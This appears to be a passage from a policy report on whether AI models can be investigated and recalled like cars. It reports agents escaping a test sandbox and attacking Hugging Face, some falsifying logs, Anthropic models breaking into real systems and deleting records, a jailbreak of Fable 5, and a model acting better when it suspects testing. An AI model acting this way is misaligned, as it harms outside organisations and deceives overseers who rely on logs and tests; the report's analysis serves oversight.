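In the second case, models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, developers give a model a hacking task in a closed environment, called a sandbox, and often switch off the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do.

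In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

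OpenAI's technical report calls this an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. GM made a similar argument about overloaded trucks, and it is weak here for the same reason. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more frequent during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

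The company also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff found the same kind of activity after a security alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the signs as missed or not acted on. Under NHTSA's guidance (2016), car manufacturers have a continuing duty to look for safety problems in products already in use. A similar duty for AI would have made the weeks after these warnings central to any investigation.

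Anthropic's incidents began with human error. The company told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped when its reasoning identified the systems as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

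In July the company described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a fault in the models. It revised that view in September, after finding that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A separate incident also weakens the misconfiguration explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

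Both companies concluded that their models had acted against their intentions, which would probably satisfy a test based on the developer's specification. Anthropic would have a partial defence, because its instructions told the models to break into a target and set no limits on where to look. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The fault could therefore lie partly in the instructions, but a developer can easily foresee that an operator will sometimes leave out a limit that seems obvious.

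Anthropic compared eight of its models in two simulations based on the incidents:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking task | Tried to leave the sandbox in other coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

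Mythos 5 is a clear outlier in the hacking task. Anthropic describes it as the most likely to try to leave in the sandbox test, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the company's own figures. Opus 4.7 looks ordinary in both columns, so a comparison with these models would not identify it as defective, even though it had deleted a real company's records. The exact rates are uncertain because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models that treated the setting as simulated were correct. All eight models come from one company, so the table is of little use for comparing Claude with its rivals.

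The same method cannot settle OpenAI's case. None of the eight models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of that incident, which suggests OpenAI's research model was unusual. But OpenAI had quarantined that model's weights, and METR could not run it for a direct comparison.

If the product is the weights, the unreasonable-risk standard gives the firmest answer. Outside organisations suffered real intrusions, and the developers could have trained the models to stop when a task was impossible or permission was unclear. Anthropic had done some of this with one of two versions of Mythos 5, which it trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task. The company released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now considers that a mistake. The evidence at the time was weak, since the two versions differed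 by no more than normal variation between training runs. That might excuse the company from a fine, but it would matter less to a recall, because a product can be defective even if its maker was careful.

The answer may be different if the product is the whole service, because Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. The car law's recall duties also concern products that manufacturers sell, and the OpenAI research model never went on sale. A law limited to released products would have missed the main cause of the Hugging Face attack. An AI statute would have to cover internal use explicitly, at least for models that can harm outsiders before release.

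### How one model bill defines a defect

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* for US states to adopt. The bill would make frontier models "products" and their developers "manufacturers", so that injured people could sue under product liability law. Its definition of a defect could inform a recall power, though the bill would not create one.

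The bill keeps the existing categories of defect (in manufacture, in design and in warnings) and adds factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person could understand, direct and stop the model in time to prevent the harm. A control that is impractical to use would not protect the developer. Courts would also consider how well the developer had tested the model, secured its weights and monitored it after release. Safeguards would have to be reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes safety training.

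Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This is sensible, because otherwise the least predictable models would have the strongest defence. Following the industry's best current practice or complying with a regulation would not be enough to defeat a claim either. Other developers' practices would count as evidence, but a developer would not be excused just because its competitors' models had the same weakness.

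Responsibility would pass to someone else only if the developer proved that this person had changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee, and that the change had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, and neither would changes that the developer should have known a release would make possible. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore remain responsible for many harms that follow when users remove its safeguards.

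An injured user's case over the GPT-4o update would be stronger because the developer did not test for sycophancy and disregarded its testers, but the user would still have to prove harm and its cause. The bill appears to reach further than car law in the case of the break-ins, because it covers harm to a state's residents and does not clearly require that the model was on sale. If the bill does apply, the weak monitoring of the tests would count against the developers.

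The bill's main limitation as a template for recalls is that most of its factors concern the company's conduct. A model can be dangerous even if its developer was careful, or safe by luck if its developer was careless. The bill also sets no failure rate, so juries in different states could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights. A regulator with a recall power would do better to start with how the model behaves and use the company's conduct mainly to set penalties.

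### What an investigator would need

Complaints would be an unreliable guide to faults in a model. Users may like a fault, as some did with GPT-4o, or never notice it. Anthropic's models were first known to have entered three organisations. The company could initially reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Complaint counts also need to be compared with some measure of how much the model is used, and publicity can inflate them, as it did with the X-cars.

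Logs are therefore more important for models than for cars. An investigator would need the prompts, the answers, the model's written reasoning and a record of every action it took with software tools. These records may contain users' private conversations, so the law would have to limit who could read them and for how long. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep such records for at least six years, and it would let a court assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

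The investigator would also need to know which weights, system prompt and filters were running at the time. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update prominently, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little detail about the changes. Investigators of GM's ignition switch had a similar problem, because GM had changed the switch without changing its part number.

When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, its team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents that they considered unreliable. At least 7% of the runs contained some falsified records, because agents had learned to make the log show a different command from the one they ran. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the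 report, although METR said that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed without disclosure. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover that question, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. A regulator would need legal powers to get this access, since a company can refuse a voluntary investigation.

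Models have one advantage over cars as evidence, because researchers can restart an identical copy of a model from the moment before a failure, change one detail and see what happens. Engineers cannot do this with a crashed car. Anthropic used this method to find that Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission, but not to further evidence that the company was real.

Finding the cause in training is harder. An engineer can examine a broken wheel for a crack, but a learned behaviour may depend on billions of weights and on several training changes that were each harmless alone. To test one suspected cause properly, the developer has to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. The model's own explanation can't reliably replace this test. Anthropic later acknowledged that its July diagnosis had relied too much on what its models had written about their situation. OpenAI and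 METR also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for answers to the test, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic ran a training experiment on a partly trained version of Mythos 5. It added more exercises that rewarded appropriate limits, then scored how far the model's reasoning distorted evidence to justify its actions, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it does not prove that their absence caused the break-in, and the company found no single root cause.

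Under *Wheels*, this uncertainty need not prevent a recall, but it makes it harder to decide which models to recall. Anthropic found milder forms of the same distorted reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes for five models. If these cases share a cause, a remedy for Mythos 5 alone would be too narrow, as Takata's early recalls were.

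## Can a model be recalled?

A car manufacturer can remedy a defect by repairing the car, replacing it or refunding its price. In roughly the same way, an AI developer can repair a model by retraining it or adding filters, replace it with an earlier version, or withdraw it and refund customers. How well these remedies work depends largely on who has the weights.

### The developer's options

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a hosted model:

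| Remedy | Speed | Reach | What it leaves unfixed | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every user | The weights, which keep the fault | Every product that relies on the model |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Every user | Faults that the earlier version shares | Later improvements, including safety fixes |
| Add or tighten filters | Hours to weeks | Every user of the filtered service | The model's own behaviour, and requests the filter misses | Harmless requests that look suspicious |
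| Restrict users or functions | Hours to days | The users or functions named | The fault, for everyone who keeps access | Legitimate work by people who lose access |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | Every user, once the new version replaces the old | Abilities that training has only suppressed | Behaviour unrelated to the fault |

Developers can restrict a product while they fix it. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while engineers worked on the software, and an AI developer could similarly switch off a model's internet access while retraining the model.

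Going back to an earlier version is quick if the developer has kept one ready, as OpenAI had when it reversed the GPT-4o update. But the old version may be vulnerable to jailbreaks that people have discovered since.

Refunds protect the public less with AI than with cars. An owner who accepts a refund hands back the car, which takes a dangerous vehicle off the road. A refund for a model that helps with hacking compensates the customer, but the likely victims are people who never bought it.

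### Does retraining last?

Retraining is the closest equivalent to a mechanical repair because it changes the weights, but it may suppress an ability without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested methods meant to make a model forget particular facts. After applying each method, they fine-tuned the model on some of the forgotten facts and asked it about others that it could not have worked out from the first set. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. If the methods had erased the facts, relearning some of them would not have brought back the rest.

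Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than treating a model after training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text on dangerous biology, using models with 6.9 billion weights. The models trained without this text resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it, over ten times as much as models treated after training could withstand. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. This approach is very expensive as a recall remedy because the developer has to train a new model.

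Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe a method that takes less computing in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The developer first suppresses the ability, then trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The second model has little chance to learn an ability that the first no longer displays. In experiments, the ability was about as hard to restore as in a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80% of the computing. That reduction is modest, and the experiments used small models.

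Retraining can also change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

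This result shows that a narrow change in training can have wide effects, and that these depend on details a developer might think unimportant. It does not show that a well-meant repair would do similar damage, because the researchers were teaching the model something bad. The damage can also be easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored good behaviour in such models with a few hundred harmless examples. A regulator should still expect a developer to repeat its general safety tests after any retraining, however small the fault.

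### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, which no car manufacturer can do with vehicles it has sold. The developer of an open-weight model has less control than a car manufacturer. In November 2022, Meta shut down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientists, three days after launch because it was producing plausible but false scientific text. People could still download the weights. Even if Meta had deleted the files, existing copies would have kept working.

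The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a warning, ask websites to remove the files and release a corrected version. These steps would help prevent accidents, because a hospital running the model has good reason to install a safer one. But they would do little about misuse, because an attacker would keep the old version. Many people also fine-tune open models and publish the results, and correcting the original does not correct these derivatives. GM had a smaller version of this problem when repairers fitted its faulty ignition switches as spare parts, because it could not identify which cars had them.

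The best time to remove a dangerous ability is therefore before the weights are public. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot offered the model on its own service in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that they became public that day.

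The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) infers that both models have the same base and differ mainly in later training. If so, some of the underlying knowledge may remain in the weights, and fine-tuning could bring it out. Because the weights are now public, Moonshot cannot tighten the restriction on downloaded copies.

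### Stolen weights and internal models

Stolen weights are at least as hard to recall as openly released ones, and the developer may not know that anyone has them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. A thief who copies a hosted model also escapes the developer's filters. The developer can warn likely victims and help them strengthen their defences, but it cannot fix or withdraw the stolen copy.

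A model used only by its developer's staff is the easiest to switch off. OpenAI quarantined the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a regulator's order. But if no law requires the company to report such a fault, nobody outside the company can check that the model has stayed off.

A model's output may also remain in use after a recall, because developers use models to write software and to produce training data for other models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers and trained a second model on those lists. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. This happened only when both models had the same base model, which is common within one company. A remedy for an internal model should therefore include a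 check on any later models trained on its output.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced a developer to withdraw a widely used model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations to defend their systems.

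Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source close to the company said the government called Anthropic at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The government sent a formal letter at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.

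The letter prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence. This applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

#### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by countries such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from all countries and did not specify which military uses it meant. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

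The more basic difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. Under Commerce's 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology is different from its release. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on enough answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the general legal framework plausible but pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such access.

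No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

#### The grounds and the evidence

The letter did not specify the danger. White House adviser David Sacks later said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave access to the workings of a cyberweapon. He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. The report did not describe what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

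Anthropic gave a much milder account of Amazon's findings. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an American export order to Anthropic would not cover. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the prompts were ones that people defending a system would normally use.

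This comparison is good evidence that the demonstrated output added little to what attackers could already get. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have unlocked more serious abilities with further development. Anthropic found that the technique had exposed none of the model's unique abilities. The government published no test showing otherwise, so outsiders had only Anthropic's measurements.

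#### What customers lost

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as the recall of a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. Most of these users had no connection with the suspected danger. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers included Canadians working in Canada, sued the US over the shutdown. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A company seeking an urgent order has reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and Anthropic's older models were still available.

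The order also interrupted safety work by cutting off the UK AI Security Institute's access while it was evaluating the models. A group of security executives and experts argued that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hindered them, ABC News reported in *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Their argument is strongest for Mythos 5, which was meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers did.

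#### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, which it blocked in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic did not say that it had retrained the underlying model.

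The company also made promises to the government. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who had represented Legion, Commerce's letter listed three: to look for and address security risks, to work with officials on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

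### How this differs from a vehicle recall

NHTSA has to prove its case in court if a manufacturer refuses a recall, but Commerce acted without proving its case to anyone outside the government. On the public evidence, Commerce would have struggled to meet that standard. GM won the X-car case partly by showing that its cars braked as well as comparable ones, and weaker models could also do what Fable 5 had done. The government could have replied that *Pitman Arms* did not require any injuries, but that case involved a steering failure, which is more plainly dangerous than something weaker models could also do.

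The car procedure would be far too slow for a model that really was helping attackers. NHTSA issued a recall order 26 months after Ralph Nader's letter about GM's wheels, while Commerce acted less than a day after Amazon's warning. An AI law could allow a fast temporary suspension, then require the regulator to publish its evidence and justify the order at a hearing within a week or two. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

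Verik's *The Recall That Was Issued* (2026) points out that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models but cannot order their withdrawal. That power belongs to the department's export officials, who do not evaluate models. NHTSA, by contrast, both investigates defects and orders recalls. Although Londoño (2026) opposes prior approval of the kind used for medicines, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* argues that the June process was in some ways worse, because an approval system set up by Congress would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

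The June order differed most from a car recall in its remedy. It took the product away first and left the repair to private negotiation, whereas a car owner normally keeps driving until the repair is ready. In the worst cases, such as some cars with Takata inflators, manufacturers have told owners to stop driving, but they could not switch the cars off. The order also defined the problem by the user's nationality, although a defective safeguard would be dangerous with an American user too. A car recall report has to describe the defect publicly and cover every affected vehicle.

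### How could a regulator verify a fix?

The 99% figure describes one technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, and Anthropic said the model may still reveal information in a very small share of cases, though not enough to help an attacker. Even so, a filter that blocks the reported prompts may miss a reworded version.

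CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5, but it leaves unclear which standard the old safeguards failed and the new ones met.

A regulator would do better to define what counts as a successful repair before the developer makes it. It should keep the faulty version and test both versions on the prompts that revealed the problem, on new variants that the developer has not seen and on a sample of ordinary requests. The variants would show whether the developer had fixed the fault or only the reported example, and the ordinary requests would show whether the repair had broken anything else. This can take many trials. If the old model failed once in 1,000 uses and the developer promised a tenfold improvement, the regulator would need about 30,000 trials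 without a failure to confirm the improvement with 95% confidence.

A retrained model might also learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced its covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. To check, a regulator would need records of how often the fault recurred after release, as a share of the occasions when it could have happened.

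The regulator would also need to know that users were getting the version it had tested. The developer could register a digital fingerprint of the weights, filters and system prompt, and inspectors could compare it with that of the running system. For an open-weight model, the regulator should test the repair before release by trying to undo it through fine-tuning, within a stated budget.

### When a model disappears

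Customers who lose a model can usually switch to another, but the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether their validation procedures, promises to customers and industry rules required a review before they switched. A hospital or bank that had spent months testing one model might have to repeat some of that work. Companies also had to check their other software for the model, because programs sometimes used it without employees realising.

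Spencer Fane notes that contracts typically offer credits for short outages and a right to cancel after long ones, and that the 18-day suspension fell between the two. American law entitles car owners to a free remedy in a recall but gives AI customers no similar right when a regulator withdraws a model.

Some people also lose a model they are attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the old model's manner, and some described it as a friend. OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. Such attachment is a poor reason to keep a dangerous model running, but when the danger is not urgent, people should get notice and time to adjust.

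A recall law could limit these losses by requiring developers to keep a safe earlier version available and help customers move to it. It could also let a regulator exempt users who pose little risk and strongly need the model. Commerce did roughly this when it restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June, but they had already been without it for two weeks.

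## Which parts of such a regime already exist for AI?

Laws on frontier models already make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Fewer let a regulator investigate a model or take it off the market, and none sets a measurable limit on how a model may behave. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, while the White House relies mainly on voluntary agreements. The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill that Congress has not passed.

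| Part of the regime | US car law | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standard | A result in a specified test | Duty to test for serious risks and reduce them, with no pass mark | Developer must follow its own published plan | Federal minimum for plans, and a broad weighing of benefit against risk |
| Approval before release | None; the maker certifies | None | None | None |
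| Deadline for reports | Five working days for a defect | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Investigation | NHTSA demands records and tests vehicles | Commission demands documents and access to the model | No new powers | Regulator can order checks by licensed private verifiers |
| Recall | Notice and a free remedy | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | Temporary suspension in an emergency |
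| Maximum penalty | $105 million for a related series | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Override of state rules | Different standards for the same aspect of performance | Not applicable | Not applicable | State duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

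### Europe's power to recall a model

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. They are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

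The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, whereas METR had to negotiate the scope of its Hugging Face investigation with OpenAI.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined. There are no publicly known recalls or withdrawals under Article 93 from the first four months.

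The Commission's recall power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act is vaguer than NHTSA's. The Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate", and the article does not specify how likely or serious a harm must be to justify a recall instead of a milder measure. The Act also defines "recall" only for AI systems (products such as chatbots), as returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, although Article 93 applies to models.

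An early draft of the Act mentioned only the return of the system, which makes little sense for a hosted service. An academic proposal from 2023 defined recall by its purpose, as any action that stops people using a faulty system, temporarily or permanently. It also allowed recalls for reasons other than physical safety, such as false scientific information or invasions of privacy. One of its examples was Italy's suspension of ChatGPT that year. The Italian data protection authority acted after a data breach and objected that the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it after meeting the authority's demands.

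The final Act is closer to the proposal because it includes measures that disable a system. Both definitions leave out free repair, which is central to a car recall, so an AI recall under either one is closer to a suspension.

The Act also mainly covers models that developers place on the European market. A research model that its developer never releases, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, could fall outside it.

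### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. This is management-based regulation, in which the state can penalise a company for breaking its own plan but does not decide whether the plan is good enough.

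Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 2026 break-ins harmed companies' systems but injured nobody, so they would not count on that ground. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The falsified records in the Hugging Face case might have met that test.

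New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The wording of this ban was close to that of the 1966 Act, but the governor's negotiated amendments removed the ban.

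Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Reports under the California and New York laws resemble the notices that car manufacturers send NHTSA, but neither law requires developers to report how much people use a model. Officials could therefore count incidents but could not calculate how often a model fails.

### The White House's voluntary system

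A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* disputed that description in October 2026, citing officials' later actions. Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

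The order does not move the United States from self-certification, the system used for cars, to prior approval, because a developer can still legally release a model without permission. But cooperation is hardly voluntary if officials can remove a model within hours of a disagreement. The arrangement also doesn't give developers the main benefit of a licence, a decision they can rely on. Anthropic had no published standard to meet before release and no clearance to point to afterwards. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats developers alike.

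The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is another set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November, in *What's In A Name?*, that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

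The auditors will therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. That may not matter much if they spend the month learning how each company operates. The larger weakness is that a company can dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, because it has only made a promise to the president. Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, accepted an independent monitor in 2015 as part of a settlement that NHTSA could enforce.

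### The FRONTIER Act's reports and audits

The FRONTIER Act would replace some of these promises with legal duties. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They introduced the shorter bill on 23 July, just after the Hugging Face attack became public. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited a model's escape from its testing environment as the kind of incident that companies should disclose (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

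The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at or before release. It must also tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
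- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must retain a licensed private verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill's definition of an incident is wider than California's. Unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, and the duties also cover models that a company uses only internally. A company would probably have to report an escape like the one in July, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

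As with cars, developers could release a product without government approval. They could not knowingly make false statements in the release report, but a reasonable statement made in good faith would not break the law. The 1966 Act makes a similar allowance for careful manufacturers. However, a carmaker certifies that its product passed a known test, whereas an AI developer would report whatever assessments it chose to make.

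The bill's closest equivalent to a safety standard is the test that verifiers apply to the largest developers. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers should choose the methods because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can revise a test. NHTSA's seven-year rulemakings support that concern.

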